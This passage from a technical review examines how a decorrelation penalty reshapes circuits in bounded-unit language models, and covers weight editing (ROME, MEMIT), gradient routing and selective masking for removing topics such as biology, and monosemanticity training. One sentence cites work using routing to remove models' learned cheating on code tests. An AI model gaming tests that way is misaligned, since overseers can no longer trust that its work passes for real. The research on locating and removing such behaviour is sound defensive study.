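At the strongest decorrelation setting, the average concept had 1.4 readers instead of 20.8. The most widely read concept, which Oskin calls a hub, had 46 readers instead of about 1,200, which is most of a layer. Causal chains in the circuits still ran through only one or two layers.

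The penalty did not make prediction worse. LAMBADA accuracy was 0.232 without the penalty and 0.239 at full strength, LAMBADA perplexity improved from 143 to 133, and perplexity on held-out text stayed flat. The small gain in accuracy is probably noise. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a conventional model of similar size from eight random starts. Among the five runs that converged, LAMBADA accuracy ranged from 0.248 to 0.274, a spread nearly four times the difference between the two July models. The training recipes may differ, so the accuracy levels are not comparable, but the spread gives an idea of how much accuracy can vary by chance. With that much variation, a modest loss could also go undetected in a single pair of runs.

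The weakest penalty removed nearly four fifths of the correlation but hardly moved the log-ratio. Fan-out fell from 20.8 to 7.6 and fan-in fell from 2.2 to 1.2, so the two changes largely cancelled in the ratio. Fan-in rose only at penalty strengths of 0.03 and above, after most of the correlation had already gone, so the average correlation is a poor guide to the shape of the circuits.

The weakest penalty, at strength 0.001, removed most of the correlation even though it can add at most 0.001 to a loss of about 3. Removing correlation that was useful for prediction would have raised the loss by more than that, so most of the original correlation must have been nearly irrelevant to prediction. It probably came from the dominant pattern that moved most units together. If so, the weakest penalty mainly removed shared background activity and left most of the useful computation intact.

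Individual units did not become more legible. The selective share fell from 78% to 62%, with a low of 51.6% at strength 0.3. About 90% of operand values stayed close to 0 or 1, so the operands were still decisive, but more of them varied too little to count as responding to the text. They drifted toward the constant units that correlation penalties fail to rule out, although the variance floor was meant to prevent this. The exact size of the fall is unreliable because most operands are only slightly above the variance threshold, and Oskin notes that a small drift can change the count by tens of points between checkpoints. The table's percentages average three late checkpoints to reduce this problem, but all three come from the same training run.

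### Shared parts or duplicates?

The penalty compares operands only with others in the same layer, and none of these can use another's output, because a feed-forward layer computes all its operands at once from the same vector. Oskin's argument that reuse shows up as correlation overlooks this. If a royalty unit is in layer 4, the units that use it are in later layers, and their correlation with it never enters the penalty. The eight-token example above put "royalty", "king" and "queen" in one layer, where the penalty does compare them, but there "king" and "queen" can't use the output of "royalty".

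The penalty compares units that read from the same unit with one another. Suppose two units in layer 8 both read the royalty unit. If royalty accounts for half the variance of each, and the rest is unrelated, their correlation is 0.5 and the penalty pushes them to become less correlated. If both do exactly the same thing, their correlation is 1, and the push is likely to be stronger once they begin to differ. The clearest case of reuse is when one fires only for kings and the other only for queens. Both depend on the royalty unit, but if both words are rare, their correlation is almost zero, so they add almost nothing to the penalty.

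The penalty can even encourage sharing. If a layer has fifty copies of a royalty detector, every pair of copies adds to the penalty, whereas a layer with one copy has no such pairs. If training removes the other forty-nine, every later unit that uses royalty information has to read it from the remaining copy.

Fan-out can't distinguish removing duplicate units from a loss of sharing, because it counts the units that read a concept whether or not they use it for different purposes. If 600 identical units in layer 8 read one concept, replacing them with a single unit cuts the fan-out from 600 to 1, even though the concept still serves the same single purpose. If ten units used the concept for ten different purposes, a drop to one would be a real loss of sharing.

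Oskin's own example looks more like the first case. It is a hub that fires on words such as "data", "school", "research" and "law", and has 691 readers. Oskin shows 24 of them and describes most as near-duplicates that fire on "research", "family" and "world". Oskin also describes a distinct unit for qualifiers such as "social", "personal" and "military". Much of this hub's fan-out was therefore redundant. One example can't show how common such redundancy was, but the hundreds of interchangeable units in the early layers suggest it was common.

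Removing duplicates may not explain all of these changes. As the penalty strength rose from 0.003 to 1, fan-out kept falling, from 7.7 to 1.4, while fan-in rose from 1.2 to 14.9. Merging copies wouldn't obviously increase the number of inputs to the remaining units. Plausibly, weak penalties mostly removed copies and shared background activity, while strong ones also made units with overlapping functions more distinct. The average correlation can't confirm this, because an average of 0.11 could mean that nearly all pairs are weakly correlated, or that the layer's 3,072 operands form groups of about 340 exact copies with no correlation between groups.

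A better test would group the readers by function before counting them. If fan-out measured in distinct groups also fell, the penalty would have reduced sharing as well as duplication. An ablation test could also help by removing a concept that several behaviours use in the original model, removing the corresponding concept in the decorrelated model, and checking whether fewer of those behaviours are affected.

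### One unit per concept, or concepts spread wider?

Oskin describes the effect of decorrelation in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the section on circuits, Oskin writes that changing a concept in the original model means editing a group of units that fire together (median size 562), and that after decorrelation the same concept sits on a single unit. But in the closing discussion, Oskin concludes that decorrelation spreads each concept more widely.

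Both descriptions could be right for different concepts. When a detector has 180 near-identical copies, any one of them can detect the concept alone, so removing the rest leaves the concept on a single unit. Each of the 21 units for the clause-boundary concept tracked only part of it, and making them less correlated could leave each with an even smaller part. The penalty doesn't require training to gather those parts on one unit.

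The claim about single units also follows partly from how the groups are measured. If a concept's group consists of the units that fire together, a penalty against firing together will shrink the group almost by definition. Even if only one unit remains in the group, other units whose activity is uncorrelated with it could still hold information about the concept.

At the level of a whole layer, spreading follows directly from the mathematics. A standard measure of how many directions a layer's activity fills is the participation ratio. For C operands, each scaled to the same variance, it equals

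C / (1 + (C − 1) × average R²)

where R is the correlation between two different operands. If all of them move together, the result is 1, and if none are correlated, it is C. The average of R² can't be smaller than the square of the average size of R, so the correlations in the table set an upper limit. For a layer of 3,072 operands with the average correlation, the limit is about 4 directions without the penalty, 80 at strength 0.001 and 1,700 at strength 1. The penalty makes it possible for a layer's activity to fill far more directions, and at the lowest correlations it must fill many.

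This doesn't show how individual concepts map onto units. A layer could fill 1,700 directions by giving each concept its own unit, or by mixing every concept across hundreds of units that happen to be uncorrelated. The crispness penalty and the limited range of the operands may favour the first arrangement, but they don't guarantee it. Oskin reports results from restoring a few directions at a time only for the model trained without the decorrelation penalty. Repeating that test on the decorrelated model, concept by concept, would show whether abstract concepts had become more compact or more scattered.

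The rise in fan-in also complicates the idea of one clean unit per concept. Decorrelation makes it easier to follow where a unit's output goes, but harder to explain fully what drives the unit. A unit that needs 15 atoms to describe could be harder to understand than one that needs two, even if fewer units read its output. Many inputs can still fit a single description, as with a unit in the decorrelated model that takes about 15 inputs and detects expressions of degree, such as "how much" and "how far".

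### Explaining the word "than"

Direct logit attribution divides a word's final score into contributions from individual components, which is possible because each component adds its output to the residual stream. Oskin applied it to the prompt "The cat is much bigger", which the models continue with "than".

In the decorrelated model, three components contribute most to the score for "than". A feed-forward unit that fires on "longer" and "more" adds 2.9, an attention head that attends to "bigger" adds another 2.9, and a feed-forward unit that fires on "more", "less" and "weaker" adds 1.9. The same three components supported "than" in all the other comparative sentences Oskin tried. In the model trained without the penalty, one attention head that attends to "bigger" adds 3.0 and scattered smaller contributions make up the rest. No feed-forward unit for comparatives is among that model's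 largest contributors.

Oskin summarises how concentrated the attribution is as a number of effective contributors:

| Model | Effective contributors to "than" |
|---|---|
| Conventional GELU model | about 1,200 |
| Bounded model without decorrelation | about 31 |
| Bounded model with decorrelation | about 15 |

Most of the reduction comes from the bounded architecture and the other penalties that shaped its units, which together account for a factor of nearly 40. Decorrelation accounts for a further factor of about 2. The decorrelation penalty also changes the explanation itself, from an attention head alone to a head plus two feed-forward units, which is more interesting than the smaller count. Both findings, however, come from comparing two training runs on one kind of sentence. For continuations that depend mainly on attention, such as the word after "They will never", hundreds of components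 contributed and no short explanation emerged.

The figure of 1,200 may also reflect the counting method. Some components raise a word's score and others lower it, so their contributions partly cancel. Suppose one unit adds 5 to a score, 1,000 units add 0.01 each, and another 1,000 subtract 0.01 each. The small contributions cancel, so the first unit accounts for the whole net score. If the count ignores signs, the contributions total 25, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,751 units.

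Oskin measured this effect in the September study, using 115 predictions from a conventional model. When contributions were counted with their signs, a median of 53 components was enough to reach 90% of a prediction's net score. Ignoring signs raised the median to 23,971. A newer version of the bounded model, with logical units throughout, needed 36 components by the signed count, so on that measure the architecture cuts the number of contributors by about a third, far less than the fortyfold reduction for "than". The July study does not define "effective contributors", so it is only a guess that its count ignored signs. The models and prompts also differ between the studies. Still, comparing 1,200 with 31 is not a safe way to measure how much simpler the bounded model is.

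Chance may also explain the drop from 31 to 15, since each figure comes from a single run. Across different random starts, Oskin's signed count ranged from 45 to 107 for the conventional model and from 9 to 44 for a version that used sigmoid units, so the random start alone can produce a more than twofold difference.

### How much the logical units matter

The September study also helps identify which part of the architecture makes units readable. Oskin used each unit's input weights to predict which of 512 candidate tokens would activate it most, then compared the prediction with the unit's measured responses. For the top eight tokens, agreement beyond chance was 58.9% in the conventional model and 78.8% in the model with logical units. For the top 256, it was −9.5% in the conventional model, which is worse than guessing, and 82.8% in the model with logical units.

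The logical operations added little to this measure of legibility. A much simpler design, whose units had one operand and a sigmoid but no "A and B" or "A and not B", did just as well, reaching 78.0% and 82.4%. Oskin attributes the advantage to the fact that the sigmoid always rises. GELU dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, so over part of its range a larger input gives a smaller output. About 60% of the inputs to a trained model's units fall in that part of the range, where the weights rank tokens in the wrong order.

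The simpler design also produced compact circuits. Oskin traced each prediction back to its main contributing components, then to the components that drove those, until no new ones appeared. The median number of components was 736 in the conventional model, 120 with logical units and 99 with sigmoid units. None of these models used the decorrelation penalty, so changing the activation function and bounding attention values can produce much of the concentration that the July study reports alongside decorrelation.

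Legibility scores can mislead when a model trains badly. Weights predicted what activated a model's units better in the three conventional runs that failed to converge than in any of the five that succeeded. The failed models' internal activity had collapsed into fewer directions, leaving less variety to predict. This is a reason to report a model's prediction quality alongside any measure of its legibility. Such a collapse is less likely in the July models, which had similar language-model scores.

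### Conventional transformers and repeat runs

Oskin argues that the penalty would reshape a conventional transformer in the same way, since such models also reuse concepts and every measurement in the study would work on them. The July experiment does not test this, because all six models in the sweep have bounded units. The conventional model is only a comparison for editing, attribution and overall quality.

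There are reasons to expect decorrelation to affect a conventional model differently. The operands in the bounded model started with an average correlation of 0.51, much of which was easy to remove. Oskin gives no corresponding figure for the conventional model, and if its units start out less correlated, the penalty has less to change. GELU units also have no upper limit, so a few tokens with very large activations can dominate a correlation. Ordinary units have no crispness penalty to keep them close to on or off, so they may more easily become uncorrelated while still mixing several concepts.

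Oskin's later work has strengthened the evidence for the architecture more than for the penalty. The fully logical model in the September study converged from all eight random starts, with an added training term that controls how closely each layer's output points toward the final prediction. Its LAMBADA accuracy, 0.234 to 0.274, overlapped with that of the conventional model, so the bounded design can match ordinary training on these tests in more than a single run. Oskin did not train a decorrelated version for that study, so the evidence for the penalty's effect on fan-in and fan-out still comes only from the single runs in July.

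That is a serious limitation because training runs often fail at this scale. Three of eight conventional runs failed in the September study, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports that ordinary training converged from only five of nine starts. The steady trend across five penalty strengths makes it unlikely that the whole change in wiring is due to chance. But another set of runs could easily change the crossover near strength 0.03, the dip in selective operands at 0.3 and the halving of contributors to "than".

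## Effects on editing and removing knowledge

In Oskin's decorrelated model, fewer units read each concept, so changing one concept should disturb less of what the model does elsewhere. Oskin's editing tests mostly support this, but they don't cover the side effect that reuse is most likely to cause. Other researchers use a more direct method, in which they decide during training which part of a network will store a topic and later delete that part.

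### How a weight edit works

Retraining a large model to correct a few facts would cost too much, so researchers change selected weights instead. The best-known early methods are ROME and MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Both treat the second matrix, W, of a feed-forward layer as a memory. When the model processes a name such as "Vladimir Mayakovsky", the activations of the layer's units form a vector k, called the key. Multiplying the key by W gives the value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

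Suppose an editor wants the model to give Mayakovsky's native language as French. The editor first finds a value v* that leads the later layers to that answer, then changes W so that the same key produces v*. All other keys should keep their old values as nearly as possible. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write the solution as

new W = W + δ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where δ = v* − Wk is the required change in the value. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys the layer already uses, and its inverse steers the edit away from patterns of activity that many other keys have in common. ROME makes this change in one layer. MEMIT spreads it over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

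Researchers score an edit in two ways. The on-target score measures whether the model now gives the new answer. The off-target score measures how far predictions move where they should stay the same, usually as a KL divergence:

KL = sum over words w of P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

Here P is the model's prediction before the edit and Q is its prediction afterwards. The result is zero if the edit doesn't change the prediction. A comparison between edits is fair only if their on-target effects are equal, because an edit that changes the model very little will also have small off-target effects.

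### Why edits spread

The formula also gives the damage to other facts. For a fact with key k_j, the edit changes the layer's output by p × δ, where

p = kᵀC⁻¹k_j / kᵀC⁻¹k

At p = 1 the other fact changes as much as the target, and at p = 0 it doesn't change at all.

For example, a layer with two units might store three facts. Fact A activates the first unit, fact B activates the second, and fact C activates both. Adding δ to the first unit's output vector would correct A but also change C by δ. The formula therefore subtracts δ/2 from the second unit's output vector as well, so that C changes by only δ/2. This halves the total squared error, but B now changes by −δ/2 even though it shares no unit with A.

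Some interference is unavoidable when a layer stores more facts than it has units. If N facts occupy d units, the sum of p² over all facts, including the edited one, averages at least N/d per edit. In the example this is 3/2, with 1 from A itself and 0.25 each from B and C. For 3,072 units and 30,720 equally common facts it is 10. Subtracting the edited fact's own 1 leaves 9, which could come from nine other facts changing completely or from all the others changing by about 1.7% each.

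Decorrelating the units doesn't lower this limit, which depends only on the numbers of facts and units. The inverse of C already compensates for correlations between units. A decorrelation penalty can help with this kind of edit only if it changes which facts have overlapping keys.

Hu and colleagues calculated p for pairs drawn from 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of strongly linked pairs, and more of the values were near zero in larger models. In the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a p of 1.00, so an edit there that changes one man's native language to French also changes the other's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a p of 1.00.

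Hu and colleagues call all such overlap superposition, but their measure can't distinguish superposition from reuse. Two keys can overlap because the layer has too few units or because the facts share a feature. Spelling may explain the overlap in these two examples, because both surnames end in "-ovsky", both system names end in ".1", and activity in the first layer depends heavily on the current fragment of text.

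### Repeated edits

A model's performance collapses after dozens or hundreds of successive edits with ROME or MEMIT. Hu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated interference. Interference builds up faster when successive edits push an unrelated fact in the same direction. If each of 100 edits changes the fact by 1.7% of δ in a random direction, the changes partly cancel and add up to about 17% of δ, compared with 170% if they all push the same way.

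Some evidence suggests that successive edits do change a model in similar directions. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) tracked successive edits to models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed varied sets of weights, while later ones kept changing the same small set, and their effects were mostly positively correlated. The study's method confines edits to a fixed set of perpendicular directions and discourages heavy reuse of any one of them.

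Overlap between facts may not fully explain why repeated edits damage a model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that in LLaMA3-8B, accumulated updates corrupt the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead focuses on directions in which the model's activity normally varies very little. Even a small edit is large relative to the usual signal there, and repeated edits rearrange the directions themselves. The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns weights and the other activity. Both describe damage to structures that many facts use, so giving each concept its own unit might not prevent it.

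### How Oskin made and scored edits

Oskin's basic edit is simpler than ROME's. It adds a multiple β of a word's embedding to the vector that one unit writes, which raises the word's score whenever the unit fires. Oskin chose β separately for each unit so that every edit had the same on-target effect, 2.0 nats (natural-log units), and then measured the KL divergence at positions where the unit does not fire.

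At token t, the edit adds β × v(t) × E to the residual stream, where v(t) is the unit's activation, so the leak depends on how close to zero the activation is when the unit is off. Suppose a fully active unit raises the word's score by 2, and the word otherwise has a probability of 0.1%. If the unit's activation is 0.1 when off, the score rises by 0.2 and the KL divergence is about 0.00002. If the activation is 0.5, the score rises by 1 and the divergence is about 0.0007, more than thirty times as large. Later layers can amplify the change, and attention can carry it from positions where the unit fired to positions where it did not.

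This is why crisp units, whose values stay near 0 or 1, are good places to edit. Across 294 units in the model without decorrelation, editing crisper units tended to cause less off-target change (rank correlation −0.56). The median off-target change was 0.000045 for units with at least 90% of their values near 0 or 1, compared with 0.017 for units below 50%. Units that fired more often tended to cause more off-target change (+0.43), probably because later tokens could attend to more edited positions.

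Depth accounts for some of this pattern. The leakiest units were mostly in the first layer, where an edit passes through eleven more layers, while the crisp ones were deeper. Comparing units within a single layer would separate the two effects.

Editing nameable units, whose output decodes to a recognisable category of words, had more off-target effects (+0.48). The off-target score depends on when a unit is active, whereas nameability describes its output. A unit with an obscure output can still be inactive outside a narrow set of contexts. Depth may also contribute, because only about 10% of units in the last layer are nameable, and an edit there has no later layers to disturb.

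The bounded units leaked less than units in a conventional GELU model, by a factor of 1.4 in the first three layers, 2.9 in the next three, 184 in the three after that and 52 in the last three. The large factors partly reflect the activation function, since a GELU unit that is off often still has a small negative value. When Oskin counted all positions, including those where the unit fires, the difference was much smaller, at 0.019 for bounded units and 0.026 for GELU units. The bounded units therefore confine an edit's effect to the positions where the unit fires, but don't make the total effect much smaller.

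### One unit against a group of 562

Oskin's main claim for decorrelation concerns whole concepts. In the model without the penalty, Oskin edited each concept's whole group of units (median size 562), and off-target change rose from 0.002 to 0.005 to 0.014 as the edits got stronger. In the decorrelated model Oskin edited one unit, and off-target change stayed near 0.0001. Both models have bounded units, so the comparison does isolate the penalty, but it sets a group edit against a single-unit edit. The single-unit results for both models look different:

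| Model | What Oskin edited | Off-target change |
|---|---|---|
| Without decorrelation | Group of units (median 562) | 0.002 to 0.014 |
| Without decorrelation | Single crisp units (median) | 0.000045 |
| Without decorrelation | Single diffuse units (median) | 0.017 |
| Decorrelated | Single unit for the concept | about 0.0001 |
| Decorrelated | Single editable units (typical) | about 0.0005 |

Decorrelation removes the leaky units. No editable unit in the decorrelated model has leakage above about 0.003, whereas the worst in the original reach 0.1. About 95% of the decorrelated model's editable units are crisp, and they all lie in the deep layers. However, the crispest units in the original model leak only about a tenth as much as a typical unit in the decorrelated one. The benefit of decorrelation is therefore small for someone who can search for a good unit, and larger for someone who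 has to edit whichever unit carries a given concept.

Editing one good royalty detector is enough to raise the score of "throne" whenever the text is about royalty, however many copies the detector has. But to stop the model from using the concept of royalty, an editor has to deal with every copy, so it would be an advantage if a single unit held the concept. Oskin scored edits by the word they promoted, and redundancy matters least for that kind of edit.

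Redundancy can't explain the higher leakage of the group edits either. If the 562 units were exact copies, giving each of them 1/562 of the edit would change the residual stream just as a full edit to one copy would. The extra leakage must come from differences between the units, such as some firing where others don't. Oskin attributes the extra leakage to the many units that read the concept. But if these edits also add a word's embedding, the later units that respond are those that read that word's direction, which may not be the ones that read the original concept.

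The constant 0.0001 is also puzzling, because the leak from any one unit should grow as the edit gets stronger. Perhaps the stronger edits involved different units, or the changes were near the test's detection limit.

More seriously, the off-target score covers only positions where the edited unit does not fire. Suppose an editor changes the shared royalty unit to affect sentences about kings. The unit also fires in sentences about queens, so the score leaves out those positions and misses the spillover that reuse causes. A direct test would make the same change to king contexts in both models and measure how much predictions change in queen contexts.

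### Edits that go beyond one word

The bounded units also make it possible to edit what a unit detects. Oskin took the average residual stream in contexts containing "king", subtracted the average in contexts without it, and installed the resulting direction as one operand of a unit in the middle of the network. The other operand was a direction for "France", made the same way. The unit's "A and B" output reached 0.35 when both concepts were present and stayed at zero when either was missing.

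A conventional unit can also detect when two inputs are present together, although Oskin argues that it can't because it has only one input sum. If "king" and "France" each add 1 to a unit's input and the unit has a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both are present. The bounded design still has a narrower advantage, because no "king" signal, however strong, can make up for a missing "France".

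In another experiment, Oskin compared a model's predictions after an edit with its predictions when the text mentioned France. Without an edit, the KL divergence between them was 0.77. Adding a direction taken from the layer's own activity in France contexts reduced it to 0.45, and the model began to favour words such as "Paris". The same method reduced the divergence for "ocean" from 0.60 to 0.31. Adding the word's embedding instead produced divergences of 13 to 30, because it raised the word's own score without bringing in its associations. The locality tests used word embeddings, so they don't show whether edits that change the model's behaviour more deeply would stay as local.

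### Deciding where a model stores a topic

All these edits start from a trained model and have to find where it stores something. Gradient routing fixes the location in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the type of text determine which weights learn from it. They pass a unit's activation a through

output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient, and the mask m is 0 or 1. The output equals a in both cases, so the model's prediction stays the same. Only the learning signal changes: it passes through when m = 1 and stops when m = 0.

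In one test, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in the middle layers, only one coordinate of the residual stream could learn from predicting "California". After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though the researchers had not assigned those tokens to it. They call this effect absorption. Once some units become useful for a topic, the model also uses them on related text, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption therefore works against redundant copies, which would survive if those units were deleted.

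To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues add extra units to some layers and route the topic's text to them during training. On that text, they reduce the learning rate for the original units, sometimes below zero, which trains those units away from the topic. After training, they delete the added units, and a short round of ordinary training repairs general damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it learned about forests and trees. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing removed more of this knowledge than data filtering, which leaves labelled stories out of training. A filtered model still trains on every unlabelled forest story, while absorption captures part of what a routed model learns from them. A design with separate experts failed under the same conditions. When all the forest stories were labelled,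 the topic was hardest to relearn after filtering. Routing also made the model worse at all other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

The method was less precise in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on general web text. A selective effect appeared only after 32 steps of repair. After further training on two virology examples, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text.

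### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that damages the rest of the model less. Their main test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In every layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. The weights of these parts are the dedicated weights, and all the others are the general weights. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

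| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Dedicated only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Dedicated weights set to zero | General only |
| Everything else | Whole network | All |

For a biology article, the whole network makes predictions and training computes every gradient as usual, but it sets the gradients of the general weights to zero before the update, so only the dedicated weights learn. For an article confidently classified as non-biology, the dedicated weights are set to zero before the network makes its predictions, so the general weights have to predict the text without them. The remaining articles, 90% of the non-biology text, train the network normally. After training, the developers permanently set the dedicated weights to zero.

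The original version of gradient routing blocks the gradient at a unit's activation, so earlier parts of the network also lose the gradient that would have passed back through that unit. Selective masking lets the full gradient pass back and discards only the unwanted updates. It also covers the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, which biology text can still update under the original version. The original version reduced performance much more than selective masking did. On the Wikipedia task, it finished training with losses roughly equal to those a filtered model reached only 20% of the way through its own training.

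Absorption occurs here as well. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the general weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although that is a narrow range for predicting how large models would behave.

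### What removal costs

Shilov and colleagues express losses as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less compute. A high penalty is the goal on biology but undesirable elsewhere. They compared masking against two filters, a weak one that drops biology articles and a strict one that also drops medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

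| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Filtering improves general knowledge because the training steps it saves are spent on more general text. Masking removes the most biology and keeps more of the related subjects than strict filtering does, but it has a 5% penalty on general knowledge (the paper also gives 6%). Results were similar when the researchers removed military topics instead.

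The masked model had failed to learn much of the biology even before deletion, when its biology penalty was already 85%, because biology text could train only a small set of dedicated weights and not the general ones. Enlarging the dedicated part to 256 units and letting biology text also update the embeddings and the second feed-forward matrices cut the biology penalty before deletion to 30%. At that stage the penalty on related subjects was only 3%, and general knowledge was 1% better than in an ordinary model. After deletion the biology penalty was 88%, a little below what filtering achieves. Allowing more sharing thus made the model much better at biology before deletion, but left more biology in it afterwards.

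### Resistance to relearning

A model can lose the ability to answer questions on a topic while keeping most of what it needs to recover that ability. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues trained the edited models on an equal mix of biology and other text until their biology loss matched an ordinary model's.

The comparison included RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a topic. The RMU model recovered in 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the masked and strictly filtered models each took 350, or 92 million tokens. The original training set of 3.7 billion tokens was 3.7% biology, or about 137 million tokens, so the masked model needed about two thirds of that amount to recover. This is strong evidence that most of the knowledge was really missing.

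The masked model had a slightly higher loss on general knowledge than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints that had the same general loss as the masked model. Masking then performed about as well as weak filtering. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was probably easy to recover. Masking therefore resists relearning about as well as leaving the labelled text out of training. It also can't stop someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

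### Later developments

The masking has to happen while the model learns the topic. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same rule to a model that had already been trained, after adding new parts to hold hazardous knowledge. With those parts deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where guessing would score 25%. The rule stops new text on the topic from changing the old weights, but it doesn't remove the knowledge they already contain. Moving that knowledge out required additional methods.

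Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several topics. Each layer has a core that is always active and one removable module for each category of sensitive knowledge. The label on a text determines which module learns from it. A developer can then switch modules on for some users and off for others. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they found evidence that one model can approximate several models, each trained with a different category filtered out. Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not used the method in its production models. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply routing to learned behaviour, such as cheating on tests of code, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

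Routing lets topics share most of the network, but developers have to choose the topics before training and label enough text for each. That suits broad categories like hazardous biology better than a single fact that turns out to be wrong a year later. Decorrelation needs no labels and could in principle help with changes nobody planned for. Oskin suggests it would also make capabilities easier to unlearn, but the July study didn't test removal or relearning as Shilov and colleagues did.

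## Does decorrelation improve task performance?

The penalty neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened prediction quality in Oskin's sweep. Other researchers have reported larger effects. Some found that models do better when their units, inputs or attention heads become less alike, while others improved performance by making them more alike. Most of these experiments used models from before 2025 and applied the pressure after pretraining, when the models had already formed their main representations.

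### The case for fewer monosemantic units

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, found units that fire almost only for French in Pythia language models of 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. When they switched off one such unit in each model, the loss on French text rose less in the larger models. From this they hypothesised that a decline in monosemantic units like these is a key reason larger models perform better, and that training a small model to have fewer of them could bring some of the same benefit.

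Redundancy would explain the observation just as well, since a larger model may have several French detectors, all of them monosemantic.

To find monosemantic units during training without labelled examples, Wang and colleagues score how unusual an activation v is for its unit:

score = (v − μ)² / var

This score measures how rarely a unit fires more than how many concepts it responds to. A unit that is on for a fraction p of inputs and otherwise off scores (1 − p)/p when it fires. A unit that fires on 1% of inputs therefore scores 99, whether it responds only to French or to a mixture of French, dates and recipes, while one that fires on 10% scores 9.

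Subtracting a constant from a high-scoring unit's output may not suppress the unit, because training can raise the output to compensate. Suppose a unit outputs 7 for "cat" and 1 on average, and the network adds a fixed −6 so that later layers receive only 1. Those layers need a stronger signal, so training raises what they receive from 1 to 2 by increasing the unit's output from 7 to 8. The remedy, which Wang and colleagues call reverse deactivation, negates the unit's output and adds a fixed 8. The later layers still receive 1, but training can now raise this to 2 only by lowering the unit's output from 7 to 6.

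They applied this to one unit per batch while fine-tuning BERT. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after they tuned the method's settings. Two of the smaller datasets accounted for more than three quarters of the gain from 79.6 to 80.2. Gains in image classification were 0.1 to 0.3 points. In the image model, each update lowered a targeted unit's monosemanticity score by only 0.013%, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training, so it is unclear how much less monosemantic the finished models were.

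The same group later tested the idea in pretraining. *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) penalised the highest-scoring 2% of activations in two middle layers of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The group chose 2% because the penalised activations then included the smallest share unrelated to the unit's main feature. Training ran for a tenth of the usual number of steps. With no worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy on three sets of questions rose by about one percentage point at each model size.

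That is weak support for the hypothesis. At 410 million parameters, ordinary dropout improved the average by the same amount. On ARC-Challenge, one of the three sets, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so small differences there mean little. The penalty's weight was also only 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹, so it seems unlikely to have changed training much unless it sums a very large number of activations.

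### The case for more of them

Yan and colleagues questioned whether larger models are less monosemantic. Using a measure based on each unit's input weights and bias, they found no consistent trend with model size. Pythia 410M scored higher than Pythia 6.9B, but Pythia 1B scored lower than Pythia 1.4B. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found a decline across six Pythia sizes using their own score. The trend seems to depend on the measure.

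*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward layer with many small networks and use only a few of them per token. A single unit in these models was often enough to identify a concept almost perfectly, while in dense models it usually took several.

Yan and colleagues then tried to increase monosemanticity during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training a finished model on people's preferences. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as a reference. The loss is

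loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))])

where σ is the sigmoid function, P is the probability the model gives a response, P_ref is the probability the frozen copy gives it, and β is a constant. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the reward margin, which grows as training favours the preferred response over the rejected one. It starts at zero, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, so with few examples a model can go on widening it by exploiting accidental differences between the responses.

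DPO by itself raised the measure of monosemanticity in the early layers of three GPT-2 models, though it fell in later layers. Yan and colleagues took this as a reason to push further, and added

0.0001 × ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

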